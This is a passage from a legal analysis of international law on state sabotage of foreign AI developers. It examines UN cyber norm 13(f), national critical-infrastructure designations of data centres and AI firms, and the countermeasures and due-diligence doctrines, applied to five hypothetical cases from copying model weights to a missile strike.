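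In their explanation, the experts make one practical request that goes beyond existing law. They encourage states to adopt policies and legislation that provide for comprehensive review and oversight of operations that may affect another state's critical infrastructure. In a state that did so, an intelligence service planning to disable a designated AI cluster would need more than an internal decision that the project was dangerous. But the experts do not say who should carry out the review, and a covert service could probably keep the results secret.

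### Political commitment, custom or aggravating factor

The UN's texts describe the norms as voluntary and non-binding, so the most straightforward reading is that norm 13(f) is a political commitment. A host state cannot demand compensation or take countermeasures merely because an operation violated the norm, but it can impose sanctions or publicly accuse the acting state of breaking a promise.

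Governments disagree about how useful such a commitment is. According to Kastelic, Russia argues that voluntary norms benefit only states with more developed capabilities. This is plausible, because a powerful state can ignore a norm and withstand the criticism. Canada, Germany, the United States and others reply that the real problem is poor compliance with what states have already agreed. A treaty would give the host state a legal claim but would not make covert sabotage easier to attribute.

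A host state would find it hard to show that norm 13(f) is becoming customary law. General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, as the ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and the Assembly has endorsed the norms repeatedly. But the Court also said that a resolution's content matters. These resolutions endorse norms that states expressly call non-binding, so it is difficult to infer from them that states feel legally bound.

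The norm's reference to existing obligations creates a second difficulty. If the norm became customary law exactly as written, it would prohibit only damage to critical infrastructure that international law already prohibits. It would create a new duty only if states began to treat otherwise lawful damage as a breach.

Kastelic notes that UN debates regularly blur voluntary norms and binding rules, and suggests that states discuss them under separate headings. Some norms overlap with possible legal duties. States disagree, for example, about whether norm 13(c), on the use of a state's territory, reflects a binding obligation. Norm 13(f) is less open to that dispute because its wording refers to obligations found elsewhere.

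A more modest argument is that damage to critical infrastructure is an aggravating factor. The operation must still breach another rule, but the damage makes that breach more serious. The 2021 experts took this view because such operations can have cascading effects in other countries, put the population at greater risk of harm and escalate into conflict.

Several governments already reason similarly about binding law. Germany regards an effect on critical infrastructure as a sign that sovereignty may have been violated, and Ireland counts significant impairment of such infrastructure's functionality as a possible use of force. The gravity of a violation also helps determine how strong a proportionate countermeasure may be. This interpretation is probably the most useful one for a host state. In case 3, the state could claim a violation of its sovereignty and argue that disabling a critical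 service for a month made the violation worse.

### Whether states have a standalone duty to spare critical infrastructure

A standalone duty would apply even if an operation did not violate sovereignty, coerce the host state or amount to force. The CCDCOE considers whether such a duty exists in its power-grid scenario. The answer matters most in cases like case 3, where the host state could rely on a standalone duty without resolving the dispute about sovereignty, and the duty could bind Britain as well as Germany.

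No general treaty creates such a duty in peacetime. Some treaties give special protection to particular facilities. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations during armed conflict. These provisions do not establish similar peacetime protection for every facility a government calls critical, so a broader duty would have to come from customary international law.

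State practice since 2015 gives little support for treating the norm as customary law. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly welcomed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia, which had helped to negotiate the norms, denied involvement.

A breach does not by itself disprove a customary rule. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that a state can confirm a rule while apparently breaking it, if it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception or justification within that rule. Russia made no such appeal, since it denied involvement. Its denial is weak evidence of a duty to spare power grids, because a government has other reasons to deny sabotage, such as avoiding sanctions and retaliation.

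The wording of public accusations is better evidence of how far the norm binds. In February 2022, an attack on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat cut off internet users in several European countries and disrupted remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. The attack closely resembles sabotage of a private developer with customers in several countries. The EU blamed Russia and said its behaviour was contrary to what all UN members expected of responsible states, but did not accuse it of breaching a separate legal duty to spare critical infrastructure.

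In UN debates, too, Kastelic writes that Ukraine, Germany and the United States were among the states that cited wartime cyber incidents as failures to follow the norms. China and Russia made the same kind of complaint. Rival governments thus appeal to the same norms when they consider themselves or their partners the victims. This suggests that the norms carry some political weight, but it does not show that these governments regard them as law.

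Other incidents are harder to use as evidence. CCDCOE's *Scenario 29* lists operations against Israeli water facilities in 2020, a treatment plant in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2021 and a water utility in Pennsylvania in 2023. An incident is relevant to state practice only if a state was behind it, and attribution is often incomplete. The United States linked the Pennsylvania incident to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and sanctioned six Iranian officials in 2024. But sanctions do not require a prior breach of international law, so they are weak evidence of a standalone duty.

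States also prepare for attacks on critical infrastructure in advance. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied this. Such access may violate sovereignty under the stricter view of that rule, but it falls outside norm 13(f) until the intruder damages or impairs something. Preparing to disable critical infrastructure is some evidence that states do not believe they have a strict duty to spare it, although they might intend to act only in wartime or self-defence.

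On this evidence, states expect one another, as a political matter, to spare critical infrastructure, but customary international law does not yet impose a separate duty to do so. A host state that based a claim only on such a duty would probably lose.

### Data centres, cloud services and AI in the 2025 report

In the working group's final report, states expressed concern that data centres and cloud services are increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity with potentially widespread consequences. The report lists them alongside 5G networks, industrial control systems and connected household devices. Being listed does not make any of these critical infrastructure, and the passage is in the report's discussion of threats, not its chapters on norms or law.

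The report stresses the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and of "the data used to train AI models". This is the closest the UN membership has come to addressing case 2. It shows that states consider training data worth protecting, but it does not tell them to refrain from corrupting it. The same paragraph notes that AI models have made malicious cyber activity easier, for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes.

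The report reaffirms that each state decides which infrastructure to designate as critical. It also extends the concern behind norm 13(f) to critical information infrastructure, the computer systems and networks that other essential services depend on. A large cloud data centre could fit that description more easily than a cluster that only trains models.

An earlier draft named health, shipping, aviation, finance, energy and water as critical sectors. In the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), El Salvador regretted that negotiators had deleted this list. Without the list, a government can more easily claim that AI is also a critical sector, but has less common ground with governments that disagree.

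El Salvador also objected that the law chapter did not mention future discussions on how international law protects critical infrastructure and data. Such discussions could have clarified whether any binding duty underlies norm 13(f). With this omission and the removal of the scale-and-effects test for the use of force, the chapter largely restated general principles from earlier texts.

Many states wanted the chapter to say more. Australia said that it failed to reflect almost five years of progress and growing agreement, and regretted that references to two joint papers by states from several regions had been deleted. Brazil, Ireland, Malta and Switzerland wanted fuller treatment of the law of armed conflict. Egypt called it "very alarming" that the new permanent forum would have no group devoted to international law.

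Governments on the other side of the debate were dissatisfied for different reasons. Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing law to cyberspace. Cuba and Nicaragua opposed efforts to apply the law of armed conflict there, arguing that states should keep the technology peaceful. In a joint statement, eleven states including China, Iran and Russia complained that the report favoured existing voluntary norms over new obligations. Israel, by contrast, saw no need for new binding instruments.

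States probably kept the law chapter short to reach consensus. Some consider existing law sufficient and others want a treaty, and neither group wanted the text to support the other's view. A detailed account of how the law protects critical infrastructure would have forced both to take a clearer position on whether existing law has gaps.

### The Global Mechanism

The working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. Most of its detailed work will take place in two thematic groups, which meet for one week a year and can propose recommendations to the full membership. Both deal with critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats and technological change, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on building states' capacity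 to protect such infrastructure.

In July, several delegations described disruption of data centres as a strategic risk, alongside damage to undersea cables and satellites, according to UNIDIR. Its summary lists Bangladesh, Ghana, Switzerland and the Pacific Islands Forum among the speakers on threats to critical infrastructure. In the debate on threats, states discussed AI mainly as a tool for attackers. France, Japan and Brazil were among those that said it could find software vulnerabilities, speed up operations or help less skilled attackers. There were also calls to avoid duplicating other UN work on AI governance, which could leave the protection of AI developers out of both discussions.

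South Korea proposed ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure as topics for the group on threats, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Governments can agree on these topics relatively easily because almost all of them suffer from ransomware. Sabotage by a state that considers a foreign AI project dangerous would divide them much more.

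UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of the thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. Their overarching theme is the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*. The groups could recommend, for example, that states publish their criteria for designating infrastructure as critical or explain how they treat data centres. Either would help an acting state know in advance which sites a host state regards as critical.

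Changing norm 13(f) would be much harder. The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so one government can block stronger wording. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* adds that a permanent forum lacks the final deadlines that pushed earlier groups towards agreement. South Africa and Bangladesh proposed new AI norms in the working group but did not secure consensus, and Russia has objected to treating AI as a separate topic.

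## Whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure and what follows if they do

Each state decides for itself whether AI developers are critical infrastructure. UN members called this choice a state's "prerogative" in the UN General Assembly's 2025 report. The General Assembly's 2021 expert report limits the choice to infrastructure within the state's own jurisdiction. For example, Japan could designate a computing cluster in Osaka but not one in Texas, even if Japanese hospitals relied on both.

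No government appears to have designated AI developers as a separate category of critical infrastructure. Several have designated the data centres and cloud services that developers use, and a campaign in the United States aims to go further.

### What governments have designated

Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to its list since space and defence in 2015. The government gave them the same status as energy and water, and promised a team of senior officials to monitor threats and coordinate the response to incidents. Its announcement named data centres but not the companies that train models in them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, proposed security duties for data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site solely for its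 own use. The site in the five test cases would far exceed both thresholds, since 100,000 AI chips draw roughly 100 megawatts or more.

EU law might not cover the same site. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 lists digital infrastructure as a sector of high criticality, which includes cloud providers and companies that offer data centre services. Its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that rented space in a commercial data centre would therefore be in a covered building, but one that trained models in its own data centre might not be. The latter could still count as a cloud provider if it sold access to its models.

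China's regulations on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, cover important networks and information systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy, finance and defence technology. They also cover other systems whose destruction, loss of function or leaked data could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The regulator for each field identifies the systems and notifies their operators. China does not publish a full list, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has designated a particular AI cluster.

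The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which a presidential memorandum reaffirmed in April 2024, according to SecurityWeek. None is specifically for AI, but existing sectors cover part of the industry. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, testified to a House subcommittee that data centres are components of the communications and information technology sectors.

Two American proposals from 2026 would create a new critical infrastructure sector, but they differ on what it would cover. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* recommends designating AI data centres. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends designating the whole AI sector, including model development (with its training systems and model weights), data centres, chip manufacturing and the platforms that deliver models to users.

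Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that in late November industry groups were still lobbying for designation as critical infrastructure. His sources feared that the designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of the industry's critics.

The Trump administration has acted to protect developers without creating a critical infrastructure sector for them. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Mondaq reports that defence, energy and intelligence agencies had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, and that these partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence and improving data centre security.

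The list of sectors may also become less important. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of American infrastructure, is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific assets adversaries are most likely to target, according to GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The government could then treat one large cluster as critical without designating every AI company.

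The host state's position in the test cases depends on whether it designates data centres, cloud services or developers as critical infrastructure. Destroying 20,000 chips in case 4 clearly damages a data centre, but corrupting a training run in case 2 leaves the building and its machines intact, so designating data centres alone would do little for the host state there. If it adopted ARI's broader definition, the training systems and weights would also be critical infrastructure, and it could plausibly argue that corrupting them counts as damage. Designating cloud services would be most useful in case 3, where users lose a service but the hardware survives.

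### The argument from designation to prohibition

The argument that designation would forbid sabotage runs as follows:

1. The host state has designated the developer as critical infrastructure.
2. States should not damage critical infrastructure.
3. Sabotage damages it.
4. Sabotage of the developer is therefore forbidden, whatever the acting state's reasons.

This conclusion does not follow, because the second premise leaves out two limits of norm 13(f). The norm is voluntary, and it covers only operations that are already unlawful. The host state could prove a breach fairly easily in case 4 if sovereignty is a rule, but designation does not settle the disputes about cases 2 and 3.

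A host state can easily designate an AI developer as critical infrastructure, but the acting state may not know that it has. Norm 13(f) covers intentional damage, but it is unclear whether the acting state must also know that the target is critical. If the host state had not published its designations, the acting state could say it thought the target was an ordinary company. That would be hard to believe about a site with 50 million users, but more credible about an obscure training cluster. A host state that wants to rely on the norm therefore has a reason to publish its designations, although adversaries could then see which sites matter most.

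### Training clusters and public services

Whether sabotage falls within the norm also depends on what the site does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains that some data centres host everyday cloud services, others are built to train and run AI, and some do both. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, two of which did both. The strikes disrupted email, payments and street navigation across Russia. They will probably also set back Russian AI development, because the sites housed supercomputers with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Norm 13(f) does not apply to drone strikes during a war, but these strikes show how an attack on a mixed site can harm both the public and AI development.

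The table shows whether each test case fits the norm's description of damage or impairment, assuming that the host state has designated the site. The operation would also have to be unlawful.

| Case | Site only trains models | Site also serves the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights copied | No | No |
| 2. Training corrupted | Doubtful | Doubtful, since the service continues |
| 3. Cluster disabled for 30 days | Doubtful, since nothing breaks and no public service stops | Yes |
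| 4. 20,000 chips destroyed | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Missile strike | No, since it is not a cyber operation | No, for the same reason |

The difference between training and public service therefore matters most in case 3. The norm most naturally refers to services that people already receive. If the site only trains models, the host state could argue that an outage impairs a future service because the public will eventually use the new model, but that argument could also cover many research projects that might benefit the public one day.

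AI is now part of many essential services. ARI reports that the US Food and Drug Administration uses it to review drug applications and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to analyse medical images. Banks use it to detect fraud, and the energy industry uses it to predict when grid equipment will need maintenance. In a 2024 survey by Ernst & Young, 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week.

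These figures show that AI in general matters to essential services, but not that any particular developer's cluster does. According to ARI, banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, since well before today's large models. A hospital may run its image-analysis software on its own computers. The host state would need to show which services depended on the sabotaged site and what happened when it stopped working.

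In a recent example, the American government unintentionally caused an outage in June 2026. The Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

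Woodward and Rogoyski consider dependence on foreign models a serious national security exposure, but "prospective rather than immediate". They are discussing cyber defence, where basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. The episode is also milder than case 3 in one respect, because it affected only the developer's two best models and users could fall back on older models or competitors. It shows that governments already depend on foreign developers, but it is weak evidence that losing one would paralyse essential services.

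Substitutes matter for physical sites too. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon could not restore data at two of the sites that customers had not stored elsewhere, but most customers resumed operations in other regions from backups or copies. An AI developer with spare capacity elsewhere could likewise move its public service there and lose mainly its training run. Such preparation would reduce the harm from sabotage but make it harder for the developer's government to argue that the site was vital.

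### Good motives and legal defences

Norm 13(f) has no exception for good motives. "Intentionally" refers to the damage, so a state that destroys chips to avert a catastrophe still damages them intentionally. Its motive matters only if it supports a defence that international law recognises. One such defence is necessity, which excuses a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

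A valid defence would probably take the sabotage outside the norm, since the 2021 experts did not mean norms to restrict lawful action.

If the state behind the sabotage pleads necessity, the host state has a good reply. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a case about dams on the Danube, Hungary pleaded necessity for stopping work that a treaty required. The ICJ rejected the plea and added that even a successful one would not have meant that Hungary had "acted in accordance with its obligations", only that Hungary was not responsible for the breach. By the same reasoning, sabotage excused by necessity is still contrary to an obligation, so it still falls within the norm's wording.

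This reply does not work against self-defence. The International Law Commission considers that a state lawfully defending itself does not breach the prohibition of force, so there is no breach to excuse.

The question is therefore close when a state pleads necessity, though its consequences are mainly political. If the host state were right, it could accuse the acting state of breaking a commitment, but a voluntary norm could not defeat a valid plea of necessity.

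### What designation changes

Designating an AI developer as critical infrastructure could affect whether some governments treat an operation against it as force. In case 3, a host state that, like Ireland, regards serious impairment of critical infrastructure as possible force could make an argument for force that it could not make if the target were an ordinary company. Other governments would still want to know whether essential services had failed. They would probably also give more weight to a designation made years before the attack, with published reasons, than to one announced the day after.

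A host state alleging a prohibited intervention could also use the designation to show that the developer's work was a matter of national policy, but it would still have to prove coercion.

Designation can make sabotage politically riskier by warning other governments that the host state would treat it as more than a crime against a company. In the United States, however, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no clear government commitment to protect privately owned frontier AI systems, and no declared consequences for states that steal or sabotage them. Industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for the paper gave top importance to a national strategy for deterring such attacks.

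Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a shorter public statement that leaves the exact response open. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic measures. Designating AI developers as critical infrastructure would not commit the United States to any of these, but would make a strong response easier to explain.

Under norm 13(h), states should respond to appropriate requests for assistance from a state whose critical infrastructure is under cyberattack. They should also respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity against such infrastructure that comes from their own territory. If the operation in case 3 used rented servers in a third country, the host state could rely on this norm to ask that country to shut them down and to ask other governments for technical help in restoring the cluster.

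According to the 2021 report, a state that receives a request for help should offer any assistance it has the capacity and resources to provide, if reasonably available and practicable. It does not have to guarantee a result. The experts suggested common templates so that requests contain complete and accurate information and replies, where help is possible, give its timing and terms. They also expected states to have due regard for sovereignty, so a request for help does not entitle a government to enter the requesting state's networks uninvited.

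Norm 13(h) refers to "malicious" acts, whereas norm 13(f) refers to breaches of international law. A host state can therefore ask for help under norm 13(h) without first proving that the operation was unlawful, and Britain could help without accepting that sovereignty is a separate rule. But a third state that also feared the project might say that an attempt to stop it was not malicious, or that the request was not "appropriate". Norm 13(h) is voluntary, so a refusal would not in itself be unlawful.

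Designation also creates expectations of the host state, which under norm 13(g) should take appropriate measures to protect its critical infrastructure. The 2021 experts encouraged states hosting infrastructure that serves other countries to promote cross-border cooperation with its owners and operators. Governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have an interest in such cooperation.

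Some domestic laws impose heavier penalties for attacks on critical infrastructure. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to set a maximum prison sentence for illegally interfering with a computer system of at least two years, except in minor cases, and at least five years if the system belongs to critical infrastructure. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of foreign organisations and individuals whose attacks on critical information infrastructure had serious consequences. Such penalties are more likely to affect hired hackers and companies than intelligence officers, who can usually stay out of the host state's reach.

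Designation may do little to make a site harder to sabotage. ARI hopes that designation would give the American industry a lead agency, better coordination and AI-specific security standards. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that it would also open access to federal services. But a critic quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) complained that Washington keeps naming things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect it". Senator Warner's office (2026) noted that the cybersecurity plans for some existing sectors were more than a decade out of date.

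### What designation leaves unchanged

Designating an AI developer as critical infrastructure does not make a lawful operation against it unlawful. A state that believes an operation must cause physical damage to violate sovereignty would have no new reason to condemn case 2. Designation also does not give the developer a claim of its own, so it would still depend on its government to protest or sue.

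Norm 13(f) also does not cover copying the weights, a considerable gap for governments that fear theft more than sabotage. NSPM-11 is partly intended to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The United States would need other measures for that, such as better security or the threat of sanctions.

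The host state also remains free to stop its own developer under domestic law. In June 2026, an American directive led to a shutdown with worldwide effects. That is not a convincing defence of sabotage, though an acting state might argue that a government willing to take that risk cannot consider the models vital. A government may regulate a company on its own territory even if customers abroad suffer, but a foreign state that disables the company's computers is interfering on another state's territory.

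### Designation as a shield

Each state decides what is critical, so a government could designate its most dangerous AI project as critical infrastructure to discourage others from sabotaging it. Norm 13(f) allows this even for a project with no users, because destroying its chips would count as damage even if only the developer suffered a loss.

This criticism of the norm is fair, but the resulting protection would be weak. Listing a project as critical infrastructure would do little to weaken the case of a state that had good legal grounds for stopping a catastrophe. It would mainly make sabotage that was already unlawful look worse.

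Other states can also question whether a designation is reasonable. The 2021 experts described critical infrastructure as the backbone of a society's vital functions, and an experimental cluster with no users hardly fits that description. A host state could make its choice more credible by publishing the criteria it used. CISA has proposed four tests for a new American sector, which ARI applies to AI:

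- The sector's assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting them would have debilitating effects on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks.
- The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

A cluster used only for training would have the most difficulty meeting the test of debilitating effects. The host state could argue that losing its lead in AI would gravely weaken national security. That argument might satisfy its own officials, but it would also give a rival more reason to fear that the project was a bid for dominance. A justification based on hospitals or banks would be less provocative, provided they really depended on the site.

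Designating critical infrastructure too broadly also causes problems at home. Companies may face new security duties, and officials have to divide their attention among more sites. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was prioritizing the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. Designating every AI start-up would make it harder to set such priorities.

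A more effective way to shield a dangerous project is to run public services on the same cluster. If hospitals used the machines that trained the dangerous model, disabling them would harm patients, which would greatly strengthen the host state's legal and political case. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want AI infrastructure built far from population centres. Keeping public services on separate machines would serve a similar purpose for cyber operations, because a state could then disable a training run without taking hospitals offline.

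If training and public services run on the same cluster, an acting state that wants to spare the public may prefer to corrupt the training run covertly, as in case 2. Those services would continue, at least until the developer released the corrupted model. But this kind of sabotage is hard to detect, and governments have said the least about whether it is lawful.

### Protecting one's own developers while sabotaging others

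A state would struggle to demand protection for its own AI developers while planning to sabotage foreign ones. Norm 13(f) applies equally to every UN member, and rivals have the same right to designate their infrastructure. If the United States designated its developers as critical infrastructure and condemned China's corruption of an American training run as unlawful, China could cite that statement against the kind of data poisoning that Corn and Jensen think the United States could lawfully carry out.

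The United States could reply that the norm covers only unlawful operations and that its own were lawful. This is consistent with the norm's wording, but China could make the same argument. The United States could also claim that the Chinese project was more dangerous. Each government might sincerely believe this about the other's project, and no international body is currently responsible for deciding which projects are too dangerous to continue.

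A government that has sabotaged others keeps its legal rights and may still protest when a foreign state violates its sovereignty, much as governments that spy still prosecute spies. But the inconsistency would reduce the political weight of its designation, particularly with third countries it asked for help under norm 13(h).

States may also disagree about how broad designations should be. Under MAIM, each leading AI power can threaten its rivals' projects, so a norm that protected all AI developers would undermine deterrence. A government that supported MAIM would have reason to limit designation to clusters that serve the public, but one that believed it was winning the race might prefer to include frontier training too, since it would have more to lose from sabotage.

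Two rival states could agree to firmer protection by treaty, as India and Pakistan did for nuclear facilities in 1988. Each promised not to take any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the protected sites every January. The promise is legally binding and, unlike norm 13(f), also covers operations that no other rule forbids. A similar agreement on AI could protect clusters that serve hospitals, banks and power companies but exclude frontier training. Verification would be the main difficulty, because either side could secretly train a frontier model at a protected site.

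## Whether dangerous AI development gives other states a right to take countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in order to make another state stop or repair its own wrongful act. A state that disabled a foreign AI cluster could admit that it had violated the host state's sovereignty and still argue that it had acted lawfully. But it would first have to identify an obligation that the host state had breached. Corn and Jensen thought ordinary AI research would not normally involve such a breach. The same is probably true of dangerous research under current law, at least until it causes harm.

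### What a lawful countermeasure requires

The usual statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but states and courts often treat them as a guide to custom. Rule 20 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition applies the same approach to cyberspace. Articles 22 and 49 to 54 set the main conditions:

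- The other state has already committed an internationally wrongful act that injured the state taking the countermeasure.
- The purpose is to make that state stop or repair the breach, not to punish it.
- The injured state has called on the other state to comply, announced its decision and offered to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights.
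- The countermeasure is proportionate to the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
- It is reversible as far as possible, and it ends once the other state has complied.
- It does not involve the threat or use of force or violate fundamental human rights.

A government that misjudges these conditions may itself be responsible for a breach. The International Law Commission (2007) wrote in its commentary that a state that relies on its own assessment of another state's wrongdoing does so at its own risk.

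Whether a countermeasure is proportionate can depend on the principle at stake as well as the losses on each side. In a 1978 arbitration, France had stopped an American airline from changing to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this harsher response because it also considered the principle at stake. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, by contrast, Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, but the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. A state that sabotaged an AI project would cite the arbitration and argue that its population's safety was at stake, while the host state would cite *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*.

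The table shows whether each test case could qualify as a countermeasure if the host state had committed a serious wrong.

| Case | Possible countermeasure? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights copied | Doubtful | Copying puts little pressure on the host state and is hard to undo |
| 2. Training corrupted | Almost certainly not | A host state that is unaware of the operation has no reason to change its conduct |
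| 3. Cluster disabled for 30 days | Yes, if proportionate | The outage is temporary and the developer can restore the system |
| 4. 20,000 chips destroyed | Probably not | The damage is permanent and probably amounts to force |
| 5. Missile strike | No | It is a use of force |

Secrecy makes it harder for a state to justify sabotage as a countermeasure. Wright, the former British attorney general, argued in 2018 that a state need not always give notice, because doing so could expose sensitive capabilities. Even on that view, the host state must learn at some point what it has to do to end the pressure. An open demand backed by a temporary outage therefore fits the doctrine much better than covert corruption of a training run.

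In case 3, the effect on the 50 million users also matters. The International Law Commission accepts that countermeasures may have indirect effects on others, and gives the example of companies that go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement. But an outage that deprived patients of care could violate human rights obligations or be disproportionate. Disabling a cluster that only trains models would be easier to defend.

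### Whether the developer's conduct counts as the state's

The acting state could try to hold the host state responsible for what the developer does. States are not normally responsible for the conduct of private companies, but the articles contain several exceptions. The table sets out the four most relevant to an AI developer.

| Article | When the company's conduct counts as the state's | What is not enough |
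|---|---|---|
| 4 | The company is in fact an organ of the state, whatever domestic law calls it | Ordinary regulation or a licence |
| 5 | Domestic law gives the company governmental powers and it is using them | Commercial work by a company that also has such powers |
| 8 | The company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Funding or ownership alone |
| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | Praise or general approval |

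The International Law Commission illustrates Article 5 with a railway company that has police powers. The company acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. A developer might likewise act for the state if the law authorised it to decide asylum claims with its model, but training its next commercial model would still be private conduct.

Funding does not meet the test in Article 8. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that heavy American subsidies to the contras did not make all their conduct attributable to the United States. Their abuses would have counted as American conduct only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control" to an armed group, but it was deciding whether a conflict was international, not whether a state was responsible.

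Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. A government that held shares in an AI developer or paid for some of its chips would not automatically be responsible for the developer's training runs, but it would be responsible for a run it had ordered.

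In the five test cases, the host state neither owns the developer nor directs its research, so the developer's conduct is not attributable to the state. Granting a licence or a subsidy is the state's own act, but it is wrongful only if it breaches one of the state's obligations.

Attribution alone would not justify a countermeasure, because Article 2 also requires a breach. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found no rules limiting a state's armaments except those the state had accepted, by treaty or otherwise. A government could therefore run a military AI project itself without breaching international law, unless it used the project to threaten or harm others unlawfully or had agreed not to pursue it.

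### Due diligence

A state can also be responsible for failing to control private activity on its territory. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, a duty lawyers call due diligence. Albania was responsible because it must have known about the mines in its waters and did not warn approaching ships. The Court did not have to decide who had laid the mines.

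Under norm 13(c), a voluntary norm for cyberspace, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) explained that a state that knows of such an act, or receives notice of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to address it. The experts did not expect governments to monitor all online activity on their territory, and they noted that a government can acknowledge a notice without agreeing with it.

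Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Most NATO members that have published a view think it is, but Britain and the United States do not, according to ComplexDiscovery. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* lists Israel, New Zealand and Canada alongside Britain as states that present it as a voluntary norm, although the scenario's analysis treats it as a legal obligation. Australia says in the United Nations compendium that if a state knows of a wrongful act originating from or passing through its territory and can stop it, the state should take reasonable steps to do so.

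The disagreement over whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace matters because breach of a voluntary norm cannot justify a countermeasure. If the United States denies that due diligence is binding, it cannot consistently justify disabling a Chinese cluster by claiming that China failed to exercise it.

Even states that consider the due diligence rule binding would struggle to apply it to a training run. The acting state would have to show that activity on the host state's territory was violating its rights, that the host state knew, and that the host state had failed to take feasible steps to stop it. Training a model inside a data centre does not normally violate another state's rights. The argument becomes much stronger if criminals use the finished model to disable hospitals abroad and the host state ignores repeated warnings, but by then sabotage can only limit the harm.

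### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

Environmental law offers the acting state a better argument, because it also deals with risky activities that are lawful in themselves. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged land in the American state of Washington. The tribunal stated in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It held Canada responsible even though Canada did not own or direct the smelter.

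The International Law Commission developed this idea in a separate set of articles on preventing cross-border harm, also adopted in 2001. These articles cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm and activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. Many people who fear advanced AI describe its risks as the second kind.

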